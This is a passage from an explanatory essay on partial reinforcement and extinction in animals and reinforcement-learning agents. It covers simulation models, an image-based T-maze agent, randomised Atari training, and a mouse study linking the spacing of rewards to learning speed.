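| 90% | 21 | 4 |
| 50% | 16 | 11 |
| 25% | 9 | 27 |

Like the animals, the inferring agent persists longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded less often, for much the same reason that Gallistel and Gibbon gave. This persistence helps if the rewards have only paused. A fault that blocks five rewards in a row would make an agent used to constant reward quit needlessly, while one used to reward half the time would continue. But if the rewards have stopped for good, the agent used to a 25 percent chance wastes 27 attempts before it detects the change.

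Simulations have produced the effect in this way. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes Redish and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent, which uses the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. After continuous reward, a long gap is new to the agent, so it can treat extinction as a separate situation. After partial reward, it has already seen long gaps, so extinction looks like training. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* similarly explains the effect as a change in the learner's beliefs about which of several hidden situations it is in.

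Like these models, the one by Lowe and colleagues is small and was built to explain animal behaviour. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* comes closer to modern training. It describes a simulated agent that learned to find its way through a T-shaped maze from camera images. The researchers then moved the agent to a different setting and stopped giving it the larger reward for turning left. It kept turning left for about 50 trials before the habit began to fade, and it started again as soon as they returned it to the first setting. So an agent that learns from images can show extinction and still retain the old habit, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether partial reward would have made the habit last longer.

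No published experiment seems to have trained robots, game-playing agents or language models with and without randomly withheld rewards and then compared how they behave when rewards stop. A fair test would need agents that have access to their past rewards. It would also need training tasks in which rewards sometimes stop for good, because agents that never experience this have no reason to learn when to quit.

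*New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (Zewe, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from MIT and other institutions added randomness to Atari games, including Pac-Man, that agents learned to play. The randomness affected what happened after each move, such as where the ghosts went, and not the reward, so the study doesn't test the effect of rewarding agents only some of the time. In some situations, agents trained without the randomness did better in the random version of a game than agents trained on that version. The researchers compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

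If anything, this counts against the idea that an unpredictable training environment produces a tougher agent. But the robot arm in the hindsight experiments did better on real hardware after training with random errors in its observations. Randomness probably helps only if it prepares the agent for something it will meet in use, and randomly withheld rewards do that only if the agent will have to deal with missing rewards.

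### Learning more from each reward

Research on animals offers a second reason to make rewards rarer, which concerns learning speed instead of persistence. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In the experiments, from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got a drop of sugar water. The researchers counted how many repetitions each mouse needed before it began to lick in response to the tone.

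| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits of up to ten minutes, doubling the time between trials halved the number of trials the mice needed to learn, so the total time stayed almost the same. Nine out of ten trials in the 60-second group did not help the mice learn any sooner. The rule broke down at one hour, where it predicted that mice would need 1.3 trials. Burke and colleagues also tested whether mice with long waits needed fewer trials only because they had fewer trials a day. Mice given just six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as the ordinary 60-second group.

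Partial reinforcement is another way to space out rewards. When the tone came every minute but only half of the tones led to sugar water, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94. Dopamine release in response to the tone developed before the licking did. With a 10 percent chance of reward, it took a median of only five rewards to develop, close to the four needed by mice that got a reward on every trial but waited ten minutes between trials.

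The mice rewarded half the time needed fewer rewards to learn, but they still needed 87 tones, about as many as the mice rewarded every time. They also ended up licking less than half as often in response to the tone, and two of the ten never learned to lick, although their dopamine response did develop. An engineer would rarely want this trade, because in most training with a verifier, generating attempts takes much more compute than marking them. Marking half as many attempts would save very little if the agent still had to make the same number. It would save more where people do the marking.

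Artificial agents don't get even this saving automatically, because the size of their updates doesn't normally depend on the time since the last reward. When Burke and colleagues tried to fit the mouse data with a standard reinforcement learning model, it wrongly predicted that mice with longer waits between rewards would need more total time to learn. Making the model's step size proportional to the time between rewards brought its predictions closer to the data. In the simple learner, that would mean raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 when half the trials are rewarded. But the larger step also applies to unrewarded trials, so the learner would give up after 8 of them instead of 16.

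Burke and colleagues prefer a model that works backwards from rewards. Each time a reward arrives, the model updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before one. When rewards are rarer, each update needs more weight for the estimate to cover the same stretch of past experience. The model fits the mouse data well up to waits of ten minutes, but it is a theory of how animals learn which signals predict a reward, whereas the agents in the earlier cases mostly have to learn which of their own actions earned one.
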